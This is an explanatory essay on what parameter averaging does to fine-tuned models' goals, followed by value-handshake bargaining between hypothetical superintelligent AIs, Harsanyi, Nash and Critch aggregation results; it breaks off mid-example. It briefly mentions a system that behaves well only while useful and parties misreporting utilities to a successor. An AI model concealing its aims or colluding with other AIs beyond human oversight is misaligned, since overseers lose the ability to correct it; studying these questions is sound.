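# What happens to an agent's goals when its parameters are averaged with another's

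## Goals, policies and parameters

Model merging builds one neural network out of several trained ones by combining the numbers stored inside them, with no further training. The simplest method is to average the numbers. Developers mostly merge models to collect skills. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models, describes recipes that produce several specialised models and then merge them into one that handles many subtasks. It gives Cohere's Command A as an example. The effect of merging on skills is fairly easy to think about, since the merged model either can write code or can't, but the effect on goals is harder.

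Two copies of a language model that summarizes online posts can be trained differently, one to write summaries that people like and the other to write summaries that are faithful to the post. Averaging the two copies' parameters, position by position, then produces a single network. This set-up comes from *LiNeS* (2024), a paper on merging methods. The two aims often agree, but readers may well like a summary with a vivid detail that the post never contained. When the aims conflict, which does the averaged network pursue?

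Averaging the parameters of two agents with different goals does not guarantee an agent that pursues a weighted sum of those goals. In theory, the two agents could agree to build a successor that does, if they trust each other enough. This kind of bargain is sometimes called a value handshake.

### The terms

A neural network is a calculation, and its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers in it. A toy network that multiplies its input z by h and then by d has two parameters, h and d, and its output is dhz. Large language models have billions of parameters.

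When a network's output decides what an agent does, the network computes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's example is a thermostat whose policy turns the heater on whenever the room is colder than 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the text the model writes in reply. A summariser's policy therefore gives the probability of every possible summary of each post.

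Training an agent toward a goal requires a way to score its actions. A reward function scores them by a rule. The thermostat, for example, might get one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for "a summary that people like", so developers ask people which of two summaries they prefer and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's score then replaces the rule.

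A reward function is part of training, whereas a utility function describes the agent. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent's choices maximise their expected value. Suppose someone's utilities are 0 for a cold room, 0.6 for a hot room and 1 for a comfortable one. Offered either a hot room for certain or a coin flip between cold and comfortable, this person takes the hot room, because 0.6 is more than the coin flip's expected utility of 0.5. If the chance of comfort rises to 70%, they take the gamble. Multiplying all three utilities by ten and adding three would not change any choice, so choices determine a utility function only up to its scale and zero point. This complicates adding two agents' utilities together, because the sum depends on the scales.

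People use "goal" for both the reward and the utility. The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states of the world an agent's actions aim at from the score that shaped the agent in training. It describes misalignment as a gap between the states the trainer intended and the states the agent learned to pursue. A summariser trained on a faithfulness score might learn to be faithful, or it might learn to copy long stretches of the post it is summarising, which could score about as well.

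Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works. The summariser began as a general language model and learned to summarise from worked examples; only then did the two copies go their separate ways. During this last stage trainers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and charge the model in training for drifting away from it. In Lambert's notation, lightly simplified, training looks for the policy π that maximises

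E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the summariser close to its old style, and a small β lets it chase reward. So even in the ideal case each copy learns to serve its reward plus a pull toward a starting point that both copies share.

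The weight update is the change fine-tuning makes to the parameters, Δ = θ − θ₀, where θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning. If training moves a parameter from 1 to 1.2, its update is 0.2. To save memory, developers often freeze the original parameters and train a compact update called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA.

### The averaging formula

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two parents with the same architecture, meaning the same layers in the same arrangement. The merged system has parameters

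θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

*Merging Decision Transformers* (2023) applies this formula to policies for simulated robots. The mixing weight λ is the second parent's share, so λ = 0 returns the first parent, λ = 1 returns the second, and λ = ½ gives the plain average. The formula combines only parameters at the same position in the two parents, regardless of what those parameters do.

If both parents come from the same starting network, the formula is equivalent to

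θ_λ = θ₀ + (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂,

which is the starting network plus a weighted average of the two updates. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, treat a shared start as perhaps the most critical condition for a successful merge. The same architecture is a condition for the sum to make sense at all.

λ is easy to confuse with the bargaining weight w, the share that one party's utility function gets in an agreed compromise. Setting λ to ½ settles how the numbers mix. It leaves open whether the merged summariser gives equal weight to liking and faithfulness, or any weight to either.

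### Why averaging numbers need not average goals

If a network has a goal, that goal is a property of the function the network computes. Two networks that give the same output on every input provide the same behavioural evidence about their goals. Averaging is applied to the parameters that determine the function, not to the function itself. Many different parameter settings produce the same function, and the average of two such settings can produce a different function.

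Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, give an example using the toy network with output dhz. One parent has d = 1 and h = 1, and the other has d = 2 and h = ½, so both output exactly z. Their average has d = 1.5 and h = 0.75, and its output is 9/8 z. The second parent's larger d compensated for its smaller h, but averaging did not preserve that balance. Zhang and colleagues also show that, for this network in general, the merged output equals the average of the parents' outputs minus the covariance of d and h times z. If the parents have the same d, the covariance is zero, and averaging the parameters averages the outputs exactly.

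An error of one eighth might go unnoticed, but averaging can do more damage when two networks store the same features in a different order. For example, a network that scores summaries might have two internal units. The first measures vividness, the second counts factual errors, and the final step multiplies them by +1 and −1 and adds the results. A second network counts errors in its first unit and measures vividness in its second, with final multipliers of −1 and +1. Both networks compute vividness minus errors. Averaging their parameters makes both final multipliers 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every summary.

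This can happen in a great many ways in real networks. Song and Zheng note that the units in a network with L hidden layers of n units each can be reordered in (n!)^L ways without changing the function it computes. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Starting from the same parameters helps largely because fine-tuning tends to leave each unit in the role it had before, so the two summarisers in the opening case probably keep vividness and errors in the same places. That makes the merge promising, but even a network whose outputs were the perfect average of its parents' outputs might not have a goal between theirs.

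### What the merged system might do

Suppose the first parent's utility is exactly reader approval, the second's is exactly faithfulness, and a post has three possible summaries.

| Summary | Reader approval | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid, partly invented | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate, dull | 0 | 10 |
| Accurate, fairly lively | 7 | 7 |

The first parent writes the vivid summary and the second writes the dull one. An agent that gives approval a weight of w values the vivid summary at 10w, the dull one at 10(1 − w) and the lively one at 7, so it writes the lively one when w is between 0.3 and 0.7.

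The merged system has a **compromise goal** if a single utility function, such as a weighted sum of the parents', explains its choices. Writing the lively summary would be a first sign of one. Better evidence would come from estimating the weight w on some choices and then predicting others, with options that played no part in the estimate. Prediction is needed because, as AI Impacts observed in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that ranks that history above all others. A utility function fitted after the fact therefore explains nothing. The proposed function has to concern the same outcomes as the parents' goals, and it has to predict new choices better than either parent's goal alone and better than a coin flip between the two.

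An **incoherent mixture** is competent behaviour that serves different goals across samples, framings or steps, so no single utility function explains it. The merged summariser might write the vivid summary on one run and the dull one on the next. It might switch when the prompt asks for a "digest" instead of a "summary", or begin with an invented detail and end with a careful correction. Researchers can test for a mixture by holding the options fixed, varying something irrelevant, and checking whether the choice changes.

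Movement alone doesn't show whether an agent has a single goal or alternates between its parents' goals, though. An agent with a single goal and w = ½ is indifferent if it has only the vivid and the dull summary to choose from, so it may pick either. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases: if the vivid summary's approval score rises from 10 to 11, the agent with a single goal now picks it, while a system that alternates keeps splitting its choices as before. Language models sample their outputs, so in practice the comparison is between frequencies. There are also more formal measures of coherence.

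Everything else counts as **neither**, and it covers cases that have little in common.

The merged system may have lost competence and produce garbled summaries that are bad by both measures. If so, it will also fail at other things both parents could do, including tasks where their goals don't conflict. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect a limit of ability and not the absence of a goal. Competence therefore has to be checked before anything else, because a summariser that can no longer compose the lively summary gives no evidence about whether it would have chosen it.

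Or one parent's goal may prevail, even though both parents contributed parameters. The resulting agent can still be coherent. Formally it maximises a weighted sum in which one weight is zero, but this isn't a useful sense of compromise, since the other parent's goal has no influence. We can't distinguish this case from a compromise using the table, because an agent with w = 0.8 also writes the vivid summary. We can distinguish them by adding an option that is slightly worse by the first parent's goal and much better by the other's. If we add a summary that scores 9.9 on approval and 9 on faithfulness, an agent with w between 0.7 and about 0.99 switches to it from the vivid summary, while an agent with only the first parent's goal still writes the vivid one.

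Finally, the merged system may do something found in neither parent, such as refusing to summarise at all. A behaviour belongs in this category only if both parents lack it and no weighting of their goals predicts it. The lively summary doesn't qualify because, although it was new, the weighted sum predicted it. The comparison should also include the starting network, because if the two updates were exact opposites, they would cancel at λ = ½, and the formula would return θ₀, with whatever habits it had before either parent trained.

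### When "goal" means only a tendency

All of this assumes that the parents had utility functions, but a trained network need not have one. Training changes parameters in ways that raise a score, and the result may be a set of habits that score well without the network ranking outcomes at all.

One response is to treat having a goal as a matter of degree. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed toward a utility function to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze is goal-directed, while one that wanders at random is not. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how the observer sets up the problem. If every route leads to the same place, wandering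 looks the same as perfect pursuit. The mouse might also take the same path whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and so is not an objective measure.

That conclusion seems stronger than the examples justify. A good fit is still worth knowing about, as long as we are told which model fits and on which choices. But the worry about the cheese applies directly to merging. Two parents that seem to share a goal may have different goals that have produced the same behavior on every test so far, and the difference may first show in the merged system.

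The problem gets worse if the agent might be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a policy has no unique decomposition into a reward and a method of planning for it. A summariser that always writes faithful summaries could be a competent agent that values faithfulness, or an agent that values invention and always picks the option it values least. Preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably identify the true one, so the observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply. This matters for merging because averaging can both damage an agent's planning and change its goal. A merged system that writes a dull summary may value accuracy, or it may have become bad at writing vividly.

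Arghal and colleagues find no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. The natural behavioural approach is to compare an agent's actions with those of an optimal policy for a candidate goal. They also examine the network's internal representations, partly because a system with other aims might behave well as long as doing so was useful to it.

Research on merging seldom goes that far. It often uses a model's "goal" to mean a measured behavioural tendency, such as its average score on a reward model or how often it refuses a request. These averages are informative, but they can hide the distinction that matters most here. A summariser that alternates between the vivid and the dull summary averages 5 for approval and 5 for faithfulness, as does one that always writes a summary scoring 5 on both.

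## Merging two utility functions by agreement

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed* imagines two superintelligent AIs that expand until they meet. One was built by humans with the goal of turning the universe into paperclips, and the other by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy with the goal of turning it into thumbtacks. *Values handshakes*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, takes its title from the post's term for what the two AIs do next.

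Fighting is a bad option even for the AI that is likely to win. It might lose and be destroyed. Win or lose, it uses resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips, and a hard-won victory could leave it too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might also do something terrible before it is destroyed (Alexander's example is triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe). And if both AIs can predict who would win, they would learn nothing new from the war.

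Alexander proposes a merger that the paperclip and thumbtack AIs might prefer to an ordinary peace treaty dividing the territory. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can replace themselves with a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor can put each resource to its best use without trading, and it acts as a single agent toward any third party.

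Wei Dai had made much the same proposal ten years earlier on a mailing list, in *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008). Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on the permanent problem of making managers and staff serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design during construction, and handing over everything they own. Checking a new machine while it is being built seems much easier to Dai than proving what program an existing AI is running.

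For the merger to work, each party has to trust that the other will hand over its resources. The goals also have to be readable, since nobody can write "60% paperclips" into a successor without knowing that the first party wants paperclips. Whether real systems could meet these conditions is a separate question from whether the bargain makes sense. The parties also have to agree roughly on the odds of the war, but their estimates can differ somewhat, as a numerical example shows.

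### Clips and tacks

Suppose there are 100 units each of resources A and B. A unit of A makes 2 clips or 1 tack, and a unit of B makes 1 clip or 2 tacks. One party's utility is the number of clips, and the other's is the number of tacks.

| Arrangement | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each resource 60-40 | 180 | 120 |
| Everything into clips | 300 | 0 |
| A into clips, B into tacks | 200 | 200 |
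| Everything into tacks | 0 | 300 |

With a 60-40 division, the clip-maximiser gets 60 units of each resource and makes 120 + 60 = 180 clips. The tack-maximiser makes 40 + 80 = 120 tacks from the rest. Each would expect the same output from a war that destroyed nothing, since 60% of 300 is 180 and 40% of 300 is 120.

If a successor maximises 0.6 × clips + 0.4 × tacks, a unit of A is worth 1.2 as clips and 0.4 as a tack, so the successor turns all of A into clips. A unit of B is worth 0.6 as a clip and 0.8 as tacks, so it turns all of B into tacks. This produces 200 clips and 200 tacks, which both parties prefer to the division. They would also prefer it to war even if each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, because each would expect only 180 from the war.

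The parties could have reached the same point by trading. After the division, the clip-maximiser could swap its 60 units of B for the other party's 40 units of A, and each would end up with 200. So the successor is better than a treaty only to the extent that it avoids the losses and risks of trading.

Counting clips by the dozen instead divides the clip-maximiser's utility function by twelve, which doesn't change any of its choices. But the formula 0.6 × (dozens of clips) + 0.4 × tacks now values a unit of A at 0.1 when used for clips and 0.4 when used for tacks. A unit of B is worth 0.05 for clips and 0.8 for tacks. The successor therefore makes 300 tacks and no clips, so the clip-maximiser would refuse to merge, even though it supposedly had the larger share.

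A bargaining weight therefore means nothing until the parties have fixed the scales of the utility functions it multiplies. They really have to agree on an exchange rate. Under the original formula, the successor will give up to 1.5 tacks for one clip. To keep that rate while counting clips by the dozen, the parties would have to raise the clip-maximiser's weight from 0.6 to 7.2.

### Why a weighted sum?

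If weights are this slippery, it's reasonable to ask why the successor should maximise a weighted sum in the first place. It could instead maximise whichever total is smaller, clips or tacks, which sounds fairer. The standard argument against such alternatives is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has four premises:

1. Each party ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery here is any option that gives various outcomes with various probabilities.
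2. The successor also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function of its own.
3. The parties and the successor all use the same probabilities.
4. If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the successor. If, in addition, at least one party finds it strictly better, so does the successor. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions,

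U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

with positive weights, give or take a constant that affects no choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result by comparing two coin tosses, and their argument carries over to clips and tacks. In one toss, heads produces 200 clips and 200 tacks, and tails produces nothing. In the other, heads produces 200 clips and no tacks, and tails produces 200 tacks and no clips. Each party has a 50% chance of getting 200 of what it wants in either toss, so neither party cares which one the successor picks. By the Pareto condition, the successor can't care either. Set its utility for producing nothing at zero. Since it ranks lotteries by expected utility, the two tosses can only tie if

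U(200 clips and 200 tacks) = U(200 clips) + U(200 tacks).

In general, the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Every lottery gives the parties a pair of expected utilities. The Pareto condition makes the successor indifferent between lotteries that give the same pair, so its utility depends only on that pair. If we mix two lotteries with probabilities p and 1 − p, the pairs mix in the same proportions, and expected utility theory requires the successor's utility to do so too. Only a linear function does this for every mixture, and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

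The successor that maximises the smaller total can turn down an option that both parties prefer. It gives the first toss an expected score of 100 and the second a score of 0, because one total is always zero in the second. If the second toss is improved slightly, to yield 201 clips or 201 tacks, both parties prefer it to the first, since each expects 100.5 of its own item rather than 100. The successor still scores the second toss 0 and rejects it.

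### Are the premises true?

The requirement that each party maximise expected utility includes completeness, the ability to rank any two options, which many agents might lack. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops completeness for both the parties and the group. It represents each party by a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and the group's preferences by a set of utilitarian rules for combining them. A weaker version of the theorem still holds, but a successor built this way may be unable to rank some options, and somebody will need to decide what it does then. The method also can't include a party that has only habits and no utility functions to combine.

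Agreement is harder if the successor must itself maximise expected utility. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a case in which two expected-utility maximisers can't agree on any such successor. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe in half. A successor that adds the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the other goal can predict this, so it won't agree to merge.

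Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss between the two goals. But an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility lies between theirs. Philosophers object similarly to Harsanyi's use of the premise in ethics. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to one of them.

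A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about designing an AI to serve everyone's preferences at once, suggested a fairly simple repair: the parties toss the coin first, then build the successor that the result calls for. That successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and each party has the chance of winning that it bargained for. Another commenter found this unsatisfying because the parties choose the lottery themselves and the successor never embodies their joint preference for it. That's true, but paperclip and staple maximisers have no reason to mind. Their more serious problem is that the loser of the toss would want to back out, so both have to give up control before the coin lands.

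Shared probabilities matter because two parties with different beliefs can favour the same gamble for incompatible reasons, which makes their agreement a poor guide to what a successor should do. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because everyone ranks the same lotteries, with the probabilities given.

The remaining condition, Pareto, forces the successor to treat the two coin tosses alike, even though one always leaves the parties equal and the other always leaves them unequal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the condition. One can keep it for outcomes that are certain and drop it for gambles. But the post on serving everyone's preferences argues that an AI with an extra term for equality will sometimes make a choice that everyone opposes, as the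 successor with the smaller-total rule did.

Whichever side is right about ethics, the Pareto condition looks much safer in a bargain. Neither the clip-maximiser nor the tack-maximiser cares about equality between clips and tacks, so adding a term for it would mean giving up some of what they want for something neither wants. But the condition is weaker than what a bargainer needs. It stops the successor from making choices that both parties dislike, but one party can still end up worse off than it would have been without a deal, as happened with the successor that made 300 tacks, which satisfied all four premises.

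### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries and needn't measure well-being. Greaves regards that dispute as largely about the meaning of words. It matters little for a merger, since the parties are bargaining over what they would choose. Greaves accepts a related objection that matters a great deal for a merger, which is that the theorem gives only a *weighted* sum, because we can't tell from one party's choices how its unit of utility compares with another's.

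Perhaps the comparison could come from outside the theorem. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing people's utilities using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If everyone's smallest noticeable increase counts the same, the scales are fixed. This may work for people, but a clip-maximiser might not feel anything when it makes a clip, and even if it did, the tack-maximiser would have no reason to care.

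Alexander suggested setting the weights in proportion to strength. This worked in the 60-40 example with clips counted singly, but partly by luck. The successor makes 200 of each for any clip weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and 60% falls within that range. Suppose the clip-maximiser's chance of winning rises to 70%. Maximising 0.7 × clips + 0.3 × tacks now means making only clips. The tack-maximiser gets no tacks despite having 30% of the weight, whereas it would have made 90 under a 70-30 division.

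Normalisation is an attempt to put the utility functions on a common scale before adding them. The simplest version scores each party's worst available outcome as 0 and its best as 1. Counting clips by the dozen then makes no difference, because 300 clips and 25 dozen both become 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the three undivided arrangements in the table score 0.6 for all clips, about 0.67 for 200 of each, and 0.4 for all tacks. The successor therefore picks 200 of each.

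This gives the parties a reason to lie. If the clip-maximiser pretends that 200 clips are as worthless to it as none, the score for 200 of each falls to about 0.27 and the successor makes 300 clips. Dividing each utility function by its standard deviation across the possible outcomes makes the variances equal. This is meant to discourage such exaggeration, because pushing values to the extremes increases their spread and so shrinks the liar's whole scale. Here, with the three arrangements treated as equally likely, the scale shrinks by only about 12%, which is too little to stop the lie from working.

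Both kinds of normalisation also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the parties discover a way to make 900 tacks and no clips. The tack-maximiser's scale now runs from 0 to 900, so 200 tacks count for 2/9 instead of 2/3. With range normalisation and the same weights, 200 of each scores about 0.49, the new option scores 0.4, and all clips still scores 0.6. The successor therefore makes 300 clips, and the tack-maximiser gets nothing, even though the discovery only added an option it prefers to all the others.

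The mathematician John Nash took a different route, which starts from what happens if the parties fail to agree. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treats bargaining as a two-person game in which both players can gain. Write d₁ and d₂ for the utilities the parties would get without a deal, which together make up the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

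(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions, and it is the only rule that meets all of them. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally. Changing the scale or zero point of either utility function must make no difference. Removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen must not change their choice.

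Suppose a war between the clip-maximiser and the tack-maximiser would destroy half of each resource, and the clip-maximiser would have a 60% chance of winning. The winner could make 150 items from what was left, so the disagreement point is an expected 90 clips and 60 tacks. Making 200 of each gives gains over that point of 110 clips and 140 tacks, whose product, 15,400, is the highest available. Counting clips by the dozen would divide every product by twelve, so the same outcome would still be best.

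So the scale problem disappears, but threats now matter. If the clip-maximiser were certain to win the same war, the disagreement point would be 150 clips and no tacks, and Nash's solution would move to 225 clips and 150 tacks. The clip-maximiser would gain 25 clips just from being able to threaten war, so it has a reason to arm itself before the talks begin. Arming brings back some of the waste that the agreement was supposed to avoid. The parties could use a disagreement point that threats don't affect, such as an equal division of the resources, but the stronger one would have to agree to that.

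Critics also object to Nash's last condition, because options that nobody takes may still affect what a party can reasonably demand. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without pushing the other below the disagreement point. With the 60-40 war, the clip-maximiser could get at most 270 clips and the tack-maximiser at most 255 tacks. Each can have about 65% of its largest gain, leaving them with roughly 207 clips and 186 tacks. Nothing in expected utility theory favours this over 200 of each, so the parties would also have to bargain over which solution to use.

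### Adding or multiplying

Some people conclude that the successor should itself multiply. Geometric aggregation has it maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^w × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−w),

which is Nash's rule when w is ½. Adding and multiplying have opposite blind spots. A weighted sum ignores the zero points and depends on the scales, whereas a weighted product ignores the scales and depends on the zero points. The product also protects both parties, because it falls to zero if either gains nothing. As long as some option benefits both, a geometric successor won't sacrifice one of them completely.

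A geometric successor no longer maximises expected utility. Suppose a single block of metal can become 100 clips or 100 tacks but can't be divided, and both parties would have nothing without a deal. With equal weights, the successor compares options by multiplying expected clips by expected tacks. Making clips or making tacks scores 0, while tossing a coin to choose between them scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the successor tosses a coin. If the coin lands on clips and the successor applies its rule afresh, making clips scores 0 and tossing again scores 2,500, so it tosses again. It would even give up a little of the metal for each new toss, until hardly any of the block was left.

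Defenders of geometric aggregation reply that a sensible successor chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. That plan already took into account the tack-maximiser's chance of winning the coin toss. This stops the endless tossing, but it also concedes most of the other side's case. If the parties can randomise between plans, any Pareto-optimal plan maximises *some* weighted sum of their expected utilities. Once the plan is fixed, a successor that maximises that sum has no reason to depart from it.

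The successor may also have no reason to follow the agreement. In the block example, a successor with equal weights is indifferent between clips, tacks and every possible coin toss, so a tiny influence could decide the outcome in one party's favour. The deal in which the clip-maximiser was certain to win has the same problem. A weighted sum that permits 225 clips and 150 tacks has to give clips a weight of 2/3, and at that weight the successor is indifferent to how it divides resource B. The parties would have to write the division into the agreement. Adding the utility functions works well when one outcome is best across a range of weights, as 200 of each was, and the parties then don't need to set the weights precisely.

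The two rules differ most in situations the agreement didn't cover. Suppose that after the merger the successor finds 1,000 units of a resource C, each of which makes one clip or one tack. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the adding successor turns all of it into clips, for a total of 1,200 clips and 200 tacks. A geometric successor with equal weights and the original disagreement point of 90 and 60 would aim for 715 clips and 685 tacks. The tack-maximiser would surely have preferred to build the geometric successor if it had known about C.

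But it didn't know, and a defender of adding can reply that a party whose utility is simply the number of tacks has no objection to risk. It should be happy to lose one windfall entirely in exchange for a good enough chance of winning another, and if it did dislike risk, its utility function would already reflect that. Splitting each discovery fairly would leave both parties with less on average, because some discoveries suit clips and others suit tacks. This argument seems right if the parties could foresee the kinds of discovery they might make and set the weights accordingly. If they couldn't, the tack-maximiser has accepted an exchange rate that may leave it with nothing from everything the successor finds later, and it has no way to renegotiate.

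## Merging agents that hold different beliefs

The clip-maximiser and the tack-maximiser wanted different things but agreed about how the world works. Harsanyi's theorem depends on that agreement. If the parties disagree about facts, they can often find a deal that both prefer to any policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a machine that will give one of them a cake tomorrow. Each has a utility of 1 for getting the cake and 0 for going without. Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. The machine could toss a coin to decide who gets the cake, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Or it could follow a bet in which Alice gets the cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it doesn't. Each of them expects a utility of 0.9 from the bet.

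A machine with equal fixed weights and a single probability of rain, p, has no reason to follow the bet rather than toss a coin. It scores the bet at ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p, and it scores the coin toss at ½ too. Unequal weights don't give it a reason either, because it then gives the cake to the party with the larger weight whether or not it rains.

An indifferent machine might still follow the bet by luck, if it broke ties by looking at the weather. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) rules this out with an example in which the machine can also cut the cake in half. Half a cake is worth 20 to each party and a whole one 30, and they disagree, again 90% to 10%, about whether the cake will look red or green to the machine's sensors. A bet on the colour gives each party an expected utility of 27 by their own beliefs. A machine with fixed weights always cuts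 the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, so each party gets 20. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it can break ties in any way, but the less favoured party still never gets more than 20. Outside that range the less favoured party gets nothing, so no fixed weights give both parties 27.

### Critch's recursion

Critch models the machine's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. At each of n steps the machine receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world then moves to a new state. The machine remembers everything it has observed and done. Each party has its own version of this model, with its own probabilities for how states change and what the machine will observe, and its own utility function over the whole sequence of states. The two versions must share only the possible actions, the possible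 observations and the number of steps.

Critch also assumes that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They still disagree after considering each other's beliefs.

The proof builds on the earlier point about randomising between plans: if the machine can choose at random between whole policies before it starts, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

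w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights that are not negative. E₁ is an expectation by the first party's probabilities, and E₂ by the second's. (If one weight is zero, maximising the sum guarantees only that no other policy is better for both.)

Now imagine that a hidden coin has settled how the world works. With probability w₁, the first party is right about the facts and its utility function is the correct one to maximise. Otherwise the second party is right about both. A single agent facing this imaginary problem would maximise exactly the sum above. It would also update its opinion about the coin by Bayes' rule, as observations came in. It follows that after any history h, made up of observations o and actions a, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses its next action to maximise

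w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂[U₂ | h].

P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability the first party would have given to those observations if told in advance what the machine would do. The expectations assume that the machine will follow the same rule at every later step, so one finds the policy by working backwards from the last step. This is why the result is a recursion. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the same theorem more cleanly.

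As a result, the machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. If Alice expects rain and Bob expects sun, it packs an umbrella for Alice and sunglasses for Bob. A machine that averaged their beliefs to a 50% chance of rain might pack the same thing for both.

The other consequence is that priority shifts toward the party whose beliefs predict the observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights of ½, rain multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. If it stays dry, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and Bob gets it. The bet is the best policy for any starting weight on Alice between 0.1 and 0.9.

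The shift in weights carries over to later days. If Alice and Bob disagree in the same way about a second day and it rains again, Alice's weight rises to about 0.99. A dry second day would return them to equal weights. Each welcomes this process because each expects to be right. Before the first day, Alice expects her weight to average 0.82 afterwards, and Bob expects the same of his. The observation doesn't have to matter to either of them otherwise. Critch and Russell's example is a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where the year matters because money depends on it.

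If the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities in the recursion are always equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. The parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Critch and Russell note that the resulting deal helps only if both remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled, and by then one of them has usually lost.

### Why one set of beliefs isn't enough

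Economists knew decades earlier that beliefs and values are hard to combine separately. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions. They proved that under these conditions the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a dictator.

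Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a related result within Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which a rational agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a probability for every event. Mongin required the group to be rational in the same sense and to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Under technical conditions, chiefly that the members' beliefs and values are sufficiently independent, the group must take either its probabilities or its utility function from a single member. If the group must also satisfy the stronger Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, no group preferences meet the requirements. Without the independence condition, the group can sometimes meet them without making anyone a dictator.

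The cake shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the machine gives both utilities equal weight and adopts Alice's 90% chance of rain. It has two options, either of which may leave the cake uneaten:

- **X:** Bob gets the cake if it stays dry. If it rains, Alice has a 1% chance of getting it.
- **Y:** Bob gets the cake if a coin lands heads. Alice never gets it.

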